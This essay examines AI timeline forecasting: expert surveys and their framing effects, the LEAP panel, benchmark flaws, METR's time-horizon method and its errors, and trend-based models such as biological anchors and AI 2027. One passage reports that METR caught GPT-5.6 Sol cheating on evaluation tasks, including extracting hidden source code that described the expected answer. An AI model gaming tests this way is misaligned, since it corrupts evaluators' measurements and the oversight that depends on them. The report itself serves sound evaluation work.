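The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities ought not to matter, because both describe the same curve. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers about HLMI from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Respondents who supplied years | Median answer | Respondents who supplied probabilities | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
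| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The typical respondent who answered in years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The typical respondent who answered in probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After fitting and averaging the responses, the 50% dates were 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

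This framing effect has appeared in the same direction in every round that Grace and colleagues examined, and for questions other than HLMI. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When other respondents were asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so the team gives both equal weight. The published date is therefore a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and a survey that used only one framing would have reported a quite different date.

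The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is much larger. It was 69 years in 2023, even though the two targets nearly coincide if respondents take the definitions literally. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several explanations in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* but don't choose one.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold science back. This would explain the gap only if respondents expected a disruption bad enough to delay AI by decades. The questions before the one on full automation may matter more. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for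 all jobs. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

If the order of the questions caused the gap, it's unclear which date to prefer. Thinking through particular jobs might correct a careless answer, much as the students who applied their past delays to a new assignment stopped being too optimistic. But it might also bias the answer, because a person thinking of one job that is hard to automate could overestimate how long automating it will take.

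The team also estimated the date in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area of AI had happened since they started working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This agreement only modestly supports the earlier date, because each researcher's impressions probably shape both of their answers, and reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

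### Effects of fitting and averaging

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different methods to see how much they affected the result. The gamma curve fit some respondents' answers poorly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that matched every answer exactly made only a small difference to the combined forecast, because the individual errors mostly averaged out.

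The averaging method made a large difference. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work because a few people name enormous numbers. When respondents said how long it would take for full automation to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but the result barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. If one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their probability from 1% to 0.1%, the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which would fall from 3.2% to 1.0% when converted back to a probability. Adamczewski couldn't use that method because many of the fitted probabilities were practically 0 or 1, and a single such value determines the result.

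He took the median of the probabilities instead, and he also combined the answers about tasks and occupations:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both targets combined, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method put full automation at 2110 rather than the published 2116. Most respondents considered full automation almost certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority still gave it a low probability, which kept the mean below 80% until 2843. The median produces a narrower range because it is unaffected by how extreme the minority is. It is not clearly the better method, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

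He was more confident about showing how widely the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers fell into one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. A single combined curve hides this split, and a reader could easily mistake it for a typical expert's uncertainty. The respondents may not have known how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

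All these dates come from the same answers, so people can accurately quote the survey for either an early date, 2047, or a late one, 2116. Adamczewski found that they have quoted the HLMI date, 2047, far more often.

### Do changes between rounds mean more than the dates?

A defender of the survey could accept these criticisms and still argue that changes in its results over time are informative, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016. If the wording makes every answer 20 years too late in every round, the difference between rounds is still correct.

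This argument holds up well for the rounds since 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both reductions of about 35%. By December 2024 they had fallen another 25% and 20%, to 18 and 74 years. The two questions produce very different dates but nearly the same proportional changes, as if the wording multiplied the wait by a fairly constant factor. The 2023 shift was also too large for framing to explain. Even respondents who supplied probabilities, which leads to later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

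The raw survey answers also fell between 2016 and 2023, so the change did not come only from the way the team fits curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 round, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. In 2023 the corresponding raw answers were 40, 70 and 100 years.

The argument fails for the years between 2016 and 2022, because the effect of question wording wasn't constant. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved slightly earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Someone who followed only one of the two questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The samples were smaller then, so chance may explain the difference.

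Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts for AI in general without a matching change in their forecasts for particular tasks. AI Impacts asks about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, against 12 or 13 years for HLMI, partly because most of these tasks were already expected within ten years and had little room to move. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later, even as HLMI moved earlier.

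Respondents may also change between rounds. The 2023 round drew on six venues instead of two, although respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Asking the same people twice is a cleaner way to measure a change of opinion. In the discussion under *2022 AI expert survey results*, a researcher on a 2019 survey pointed out that their survey had repeated the 2016 questions with some of the same people, whereas the 2022 round had asked mostly new people.

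Even a real change of opinion is only indirect evidence about AI. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and researchers may have learned from it that progress was faster than they had thought, or they may have been swayed by the excitement. If they did learn from it, they may still be adjusting too slowly. The HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, and forecasters who can predict that their next forecast will be earlier should already have changed their current one. Three moves are too few to prove that researchers adjust too slowly, but they are a reason not to treat 2042 as final.

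### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP as a panel, so it can ask the same people new questions and updated versions of old ones. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, which shows whether specialists' forecasts differ from theirs.

In its April and May 2026 wave, the institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' conditional median for AGI was 2050, which suggests that they expect about 20 of the 24 years before AGI to come after the software milestone, although these are medians of separate answers. The panelists will soon learn whether they were right about the milestone, but they will learn little from it about the much longer period that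 follows.

The LEAP and AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. LEAP's target is easier in most ways, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the human. Yet the LEAP experts, who answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, gave a date eight years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI. LEAP does set a higher standard of skill and require a product on the market, and the respondents were different people. Still, the comparison is another sign that such dates depend heavily on who answers and how the question describes the target.

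LEAP needs a way to decide whether AGI has arrived, and there is no agreed test. AI Impacts avoids this problem by never scoring its long-range answers. LEAP leaves the decision to a majority of its panelists, which makes the question answerable, but a panel that is slow to call anything AGI would produce a later date for the same technology.

The same question format led to a mistake in the institute's 2025 report. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that reality was closest to each. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism, notably from the blogger titotal, the institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the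 rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% of the panel to claim that it has. The share she should predict is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Her answer is 23% even though her probability is 10%. The two numbers are sure to match only if she expects the whole panel to agree on what happened. The panelists disagree widely about the future, so they may also disagree about the present. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

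### Opinion at a date

A survey directly measures what a group of people believed when they answered. A larger sample measures those beliefs more precisely but doesn't make them more accurate. The uncertainty band around the average HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this was because more researchers responded, not because they agreed more. The nearly 3,000 respondents also follow the same news and read the same papers, so their forecasts aren't independent pieces of evidence about the future.

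AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, still defends it, arguing that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. A survey can also refute false claims about what experts believe, such as that no serious researcher expects HLMI within 20 years, or that researchers agree it is close.

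The date of a survey's fieldwork matters because forecasts can change before the results are published. AI Impacts published its latest survey answers 21 months after collecting them, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast both earlier and later within about that time. The headline "researchers expect human-level machines by 2042" describes what researchers thought in December 2024.

More recent polls exist, but their questions differ. In the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that Playtech reported, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. But 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said this while also placing AGI within five years or in the past. Those answers are consistent for someone who expects the breakthrough soon, but hard to understand from anyone who thinks AGI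 is already here. The poll is also too small to show how far opinion has moved since December 2024.

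## Measured trends in AI capability and their faults

Besides surveying people's impressions of AI progress, forecasters can measure progress and extend the trend, as Farmer and Lafond did with the costs of technologies. The main measures for AI are training compute, benchmark scores, an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon.

### Computing power and test scores

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make an AI model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which means it grew more than elevenfold a year. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investors who have money at stake. But compute is an input, so a forecaster who knew exactly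 how much companies would use in 2030 would still have to guess what the resulting AI could do.

Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but their trends flatten as models approach the maximum score. Kwa and colleagues point out that some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, contain only questions that the best models got wrong when the tests were built. The first scores are therefore low by design, which may exaggerate the later rise.

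Some benchmark questions are also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests make scores too low and exposure in training makes them too high, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes corrections to a benchmark of very hard mathematics in which 42% of the problems needed fixing. Scores from before and after such corrections aren't comparable.

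Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so harder benchmarks can still measure progress when easier ones saturate. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the combined score is harder to interpret, because nothing outside the index gives its points a meaning. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, but nobody knows how many points AGI would need.

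Whether a model is on trend can depend on the comparison. In a discussion on Todd's blog, one person thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, was on trend on Epoch's index. But on Anthropic's version of the index, it seemed to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months. Another person replied that both readings used Anthropic's data, and that one converted the data to Epoch's scale to allow comparison with other companies' models.

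### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability in human working time, so it has no ceiling at 100% and its unit isn't arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest is making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster, which takes eight hours.

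METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful participants' times. For some tasks it had no usable human times, so it used estimates.

Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results it fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the length of a task, the AI's predicted chance of success is

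p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β that best fit the AI's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results. The curve then predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks and 80% on 72-minute tasks.

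In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time, and a sets the height of the line. The first analysis covered models from GPT-2 (2019), which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3 (2025), which had a horizon of 110 minutes. The estimate of D was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

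The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. AIs usually finish the same tasks several times faster, so it is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, though it is easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements.

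### From 12 hours to a working month

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. The choice of starting year therefore greatly affects any forecast.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. She starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The number of doublings she needs is

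log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

She multiplies this by the doubling time to get the wait in days. If METR has overstated every horizon tenfold, Opus 4.6's true horizon is only 1.2 hours. The line moves down but keeps its slope, so reaching 167 hours takes 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10).

| Doubling time (days) | Wait from 12 to 167 hours (days) | Extra wait if all horizons are overstated tenfold (days) | Total (days) |
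|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 | 337 | 294 | 631 |
| 130.8 | 497 | 435 | 931 |
| 196.5 | 746 | 653 | 1,399 |

Without the tenfold error, the waits in the first column give dates from early 2027 to early 2028. An error that large would discredit most measurements, but here it delays the dates by less than two years. Kwa and colleagues made this argument themselves in 2025, and it's the best reason to take the trend seriously despite poor data on individual models.

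The effect of an error in the slope, unlike that of an error in level, grows with the distance to the target. The fastest and slowest rows differ by 410 days for a working month and by 796 days for a working year of 2,000 hours. A tenfold error in level shifts the forecast by the same 294 to 653 days for either target. For a distant target, the doubling time therefore matters more than whether Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours.

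The forecast date also depends on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues extended their fitted line rather than starting from the newest model, and estimated that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month around mid-2029. On that line, a model from February 2026 would have a horizon of about 2.6 hours. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was more than four times that long, so starting from it gives a date before mid-2029 even with the slowest doubling time in the table. Either progress has sped up since 2024, as METR suspected in 2025 when it had data on few recent models, or the newest measurements are too high.

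All three doubling times predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. A curve-fitting mistake had inflated recent models' horizons, and METR (2026) reported that fixing it lowered them by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress. The fix also makes the trend slightly slower, because it affected older models less. The horizon had doubled about six and a half times between the later of two GPT-4 versions and Claude Opus 4.5, so lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by a third of a doubling would lengthen the doubling time by only about 5%.

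More recent estimates fall between METR's two fastest, or close to the slower of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that in April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons. At 4 to 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a working month by about mid-2027.

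Forecasters often put an uncertainty band around such a date, but the band may leave out most of the possible error. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to tasks that take a working day, week, month and year. It calculates its bands by repeating the projection 10,000 times with different random selections of models. The paper states that these bands ignore the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, and that its dates hold only if the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues' range of about two years likewise excludes changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which they considered the larger uncertainties.

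### Errors that change the slope

In the tenfold example, METR overstates all horizons by the same factor. If the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones, it changes the slope of the trend line, and the forecast becomes less accurate the further it extends.

Kwa and colleagues found a different growth rate when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. For 2024 models, time horizons doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench. SWE-bench's task lengths came from people who estimated how long an engineer familiar with the software would need. Compared with METR's contractors, they underestimated the easiest tasks most. Weak models succeed mainly on easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short, and growth from those models to later ones looked too fast. METR thinks this probably explains at least part of the difference.

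METR's own long tasks could have a similar problem. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged collection that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and estimated the rest. In a January note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa relayed a colleague's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. He still trusts the long-run slope because task lengths vary about ten thousandfold, from seconds to many hours, and even an error that grows with task length is small by comparison. This argument is strongest for the whole series since 2019. The fast trends since 2023 and 2024 cover a much smaller range of horizons, so the same error would change their slopes more.

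The January update shows how much the recent slope depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the AIs themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new collection is better, but says it probably represents a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

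Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks with a model that estimates how hard each task is for AIs, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AIs than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

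This mainly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, some of which move outside METR's confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth, and when they plotted their own estimates of the AIs' ability, rescaled to match METR's graph, the result was almost identical to it. Their finding is more worrying for extrapolation, because no one knows how hard 100-hour tasks will be for AI compared with 10-hour tasks. If difficulty again barely rises with task length over some range, the horizon could jump, and if difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving.

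### Errors in a single model's horizon

METR's confidence intervals are wide. In the January update, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval mainly reflects how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include. It leaves out the further uncertainty from errors in the task lengths. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are especially likely to be overestimated, since a task can end up among the longest because somebody overestimated it.

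To test how much noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in the result and can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60% for the best models.

Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public also lowered Opus 4.6's horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. Training on the public tasks could also explain the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible. Even if METR is right, the case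 shows how much four tasks can change the result.

The shape of the fitted curve can give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes there flatten the fit and move the 50% point to longer tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* criticises the fit for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded on around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four, and the smooth curve matched neither result well.

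Horizons also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it through a task. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old harness and its new one. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old harness to 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Many of these differences could be due to chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old harness.

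The largest disagreement between estimates came from how cheating was counted. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because the exclusion removed all the data on several important long tasks. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Because that judgement relied partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

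The table converts some of these differences into days of progress, using the doubling time of 130.8 days.

| Change | Factor | Equivalent progress (days) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 correction, at its largest | 1.25 | 42 |
| GPT-5, old or new tasks | 1.55 | 83 |
| Opus 4.6, with or without noise in task lengths | 1.57 | 85 |
| Opus 4.6, all tasks or private tasks only | 1.67 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure or success | at least 24 | at least 599 |

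The first four faults would hardly matter to someone forecasting the 2030s. The last matters more because it affects the newest models most. If METR can't tell whether the best current model has a time horizon of 11 hours or 270, it can't tell whether the trend has slowed or sped up.

METR's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the strongest models. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR's progress report for February 2026 described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. METR (2026) concluded that it would have to design longer tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models with measurements above that length. The 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon, so models can improve further before it exceeds the range of the tasks, but it is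 also more sensitive to which curve METR fits. Longer tasks would help, though timing people on them is expensive. Ten people attempting a 167-hour task would need 1,670 hours, about two-thirds of all the human working time in METR's original study.

### Tidy tasks and real jobs

Critics make the more basic objection that a 50% success rate on well-defined programming tasks, even if METR measured it perfectly, may be weak evidence of whether an AI can do someone's job. Half the attempts fail, and an employer may need to spend time identifying the failures. Kwa's note says that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. METR can't measure horizons at such levels. For 99%, it would need about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, since even a perfect AI would look unreliable if 2% of the tasks were broken.

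METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and a program can usually check the answer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working, and found that AIs did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

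A time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AIs' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A 12-hour horizon therefore means something like the work a newcomer does in 12 hours, which an experienced employee might finish in one or two. The tenfold error in the worked example is well within this range.

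The gaps are larger for other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some areas, human time may be the wrong measure altogether. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with AI success, although price should reflect the hours involved. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding and a broad range of economically relevant tasks as other areas where human time predicted AI success poorly.

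Defenders of the trend can reply in part that a hundredfold shorter horizon is 6.6 doublings behind, or 1.6 to 3.6 years at METR's three doubling times. Several kinds of evidence suggest that measures that show lower capability rise at a similar rate. In the 2025 analysis, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Performance improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that the strikingly clear trend across very different tasks suggests METR is measuring something real.

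The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the slow areas keep improving at the same rate, and it doesn't cover work that nobody has managed to measure. METR's messier tasks are also only somewhat messier than its others. Kwa and colleagues say their checks don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs. Companies can also train their models on almost any task a program can score, so scores on benchmarks of such tasks may improve faster than performance on everything else. Kwa says avoiding this completely would mean building more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

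Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect measures instead of relying on one, and using private tests and tests that get new questions every month. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly call METR's trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. The measures all show AI improving quickly, and both Epoch's index and METR's horizon show faster progress since 2024. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same models produce all the scores, and training on one kind of test can raise the results on several. The measures also agree less about speed than about direction. The doubling times for 2024 models are 70 and 143 days, and that difference alone changes a forecast that extrapolates 3.8 doublings by about nine months.

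## Models that turn trends into dates

Timeline models produce a date by combining a trend with a threshold, the level on the trend line that stands for the event. The forecaster has to choose this threshold without data on where it lies, because no AI has crossed it. More elaborate models also estimate how much AI will speed up its own development along the way.

### Biological anchors

The most influential early model appeared in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a long draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), and then estimated when somebody would be able to afford it.

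She first estimated the brain's computation. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had concluded that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, though he thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible.

The second step was to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, which is far more than running it takes. Nobody had trained one, so Cotra used several analogies, which she called anchors. One was the computation a person's brain does while growing up, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over roughly a billion seconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the evolution of the human brain, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Her other anchors mostly fell in between. She extrapolated them from the amount of data that existing neural networks needed, and gave them most of the weight.

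The third step was to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. Computers get cheaper, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, and companies spend more. If hardware and algorithms each double what a dollar buys every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, the combined growth is 1.3 doublings a year. A tenfold increase in the threshold takes 3.3 doublings, so it delays the forecast by about 2.6 years. The 17 factors of ten between the lifetime figure and the evolution figure add 43 years, or more if spending stops growing.

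Cotra's median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, though she had learned nothing new about the brain. One reason was fast progress in AI. Another was that she had lowered the bar for the AI she was forecasting. She thought an AI that could automate AI research would be enough, because it could bring about the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about tenuous assumptions applies to this kind of model, and Cotra presented the anchors as rough. Training runs so far have tested only the low end of their range. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the simple lifetime figure, and GPT-4 did not transform society. Direct evidence has not yet narrowed the rest of the range, which spans 16 factors of ten.

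### The curve in *AI 2027*

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate METR's time horizon, so they could set the threshold as a length of task instead of an amount of computation. The timelines model published alongside *AI 2027* forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended the trend until the horizon seemed long enough for such an AI. In many of the model's simulations the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

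The blogger titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total never exceeds 10D. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months. titotal pointed out that the date therefore hardly depends on the starting horizon, which is the main thing METR measures. The table illustrates this with the wait until AI can do tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours).

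| Horizon at the start | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |
| 1 millisecond | 147 months | 44 months |

In the last column, making the AI 900,000 times worse delays the forecast date by only ten months. titotal also objected that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted the earlier horizons badly.

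Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but he defended the model's faster-than-exponential growth. If an AI that can do everything people can do ever arrives, it will have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential curve never does. Long tasks may also resemble each other more than short ones do, so an AI that can manage a one-year project would need few new skills for a two-year one.

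The first argument is correct about the end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun. The horizon could grow exponentially for another ten years and then shoot up. Evidence for the 10% would have to come from the recent measurements, which METR's choice of tasks affects most. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues themselves listed this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different predictions.

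### A lower threshold in April 2026

Around the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new model, the AI Futures Model. It tracks the trend in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The threshold is the effective compute needed for an automated coder, and the project first set it by asking what time horizon such an AI would have.

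In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 because he shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based mainly on new METR data, and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. A simple extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 72 minutes, assuming steady doubling, gives an idea of how much each change mattered.

| Doubling time | Wait for a three-year horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
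|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 months | 59 months |
| 4 months | 49 months | 43 months |

The faster doubling alone takes about 18 months off the wait, and the lower threshold alone takes off about 9. Data therefore account for most of the change, though the line between data and judgement isn't sharp. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they revised the doubling time partly because of further analysis of measurements they already had. (The waits are longer than Kokotajlo's own forecast because the simple version leaves out any acceleration.)

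Lifland's forecast supports the same reading. His median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's, and the update mentions no cut in his threshold.

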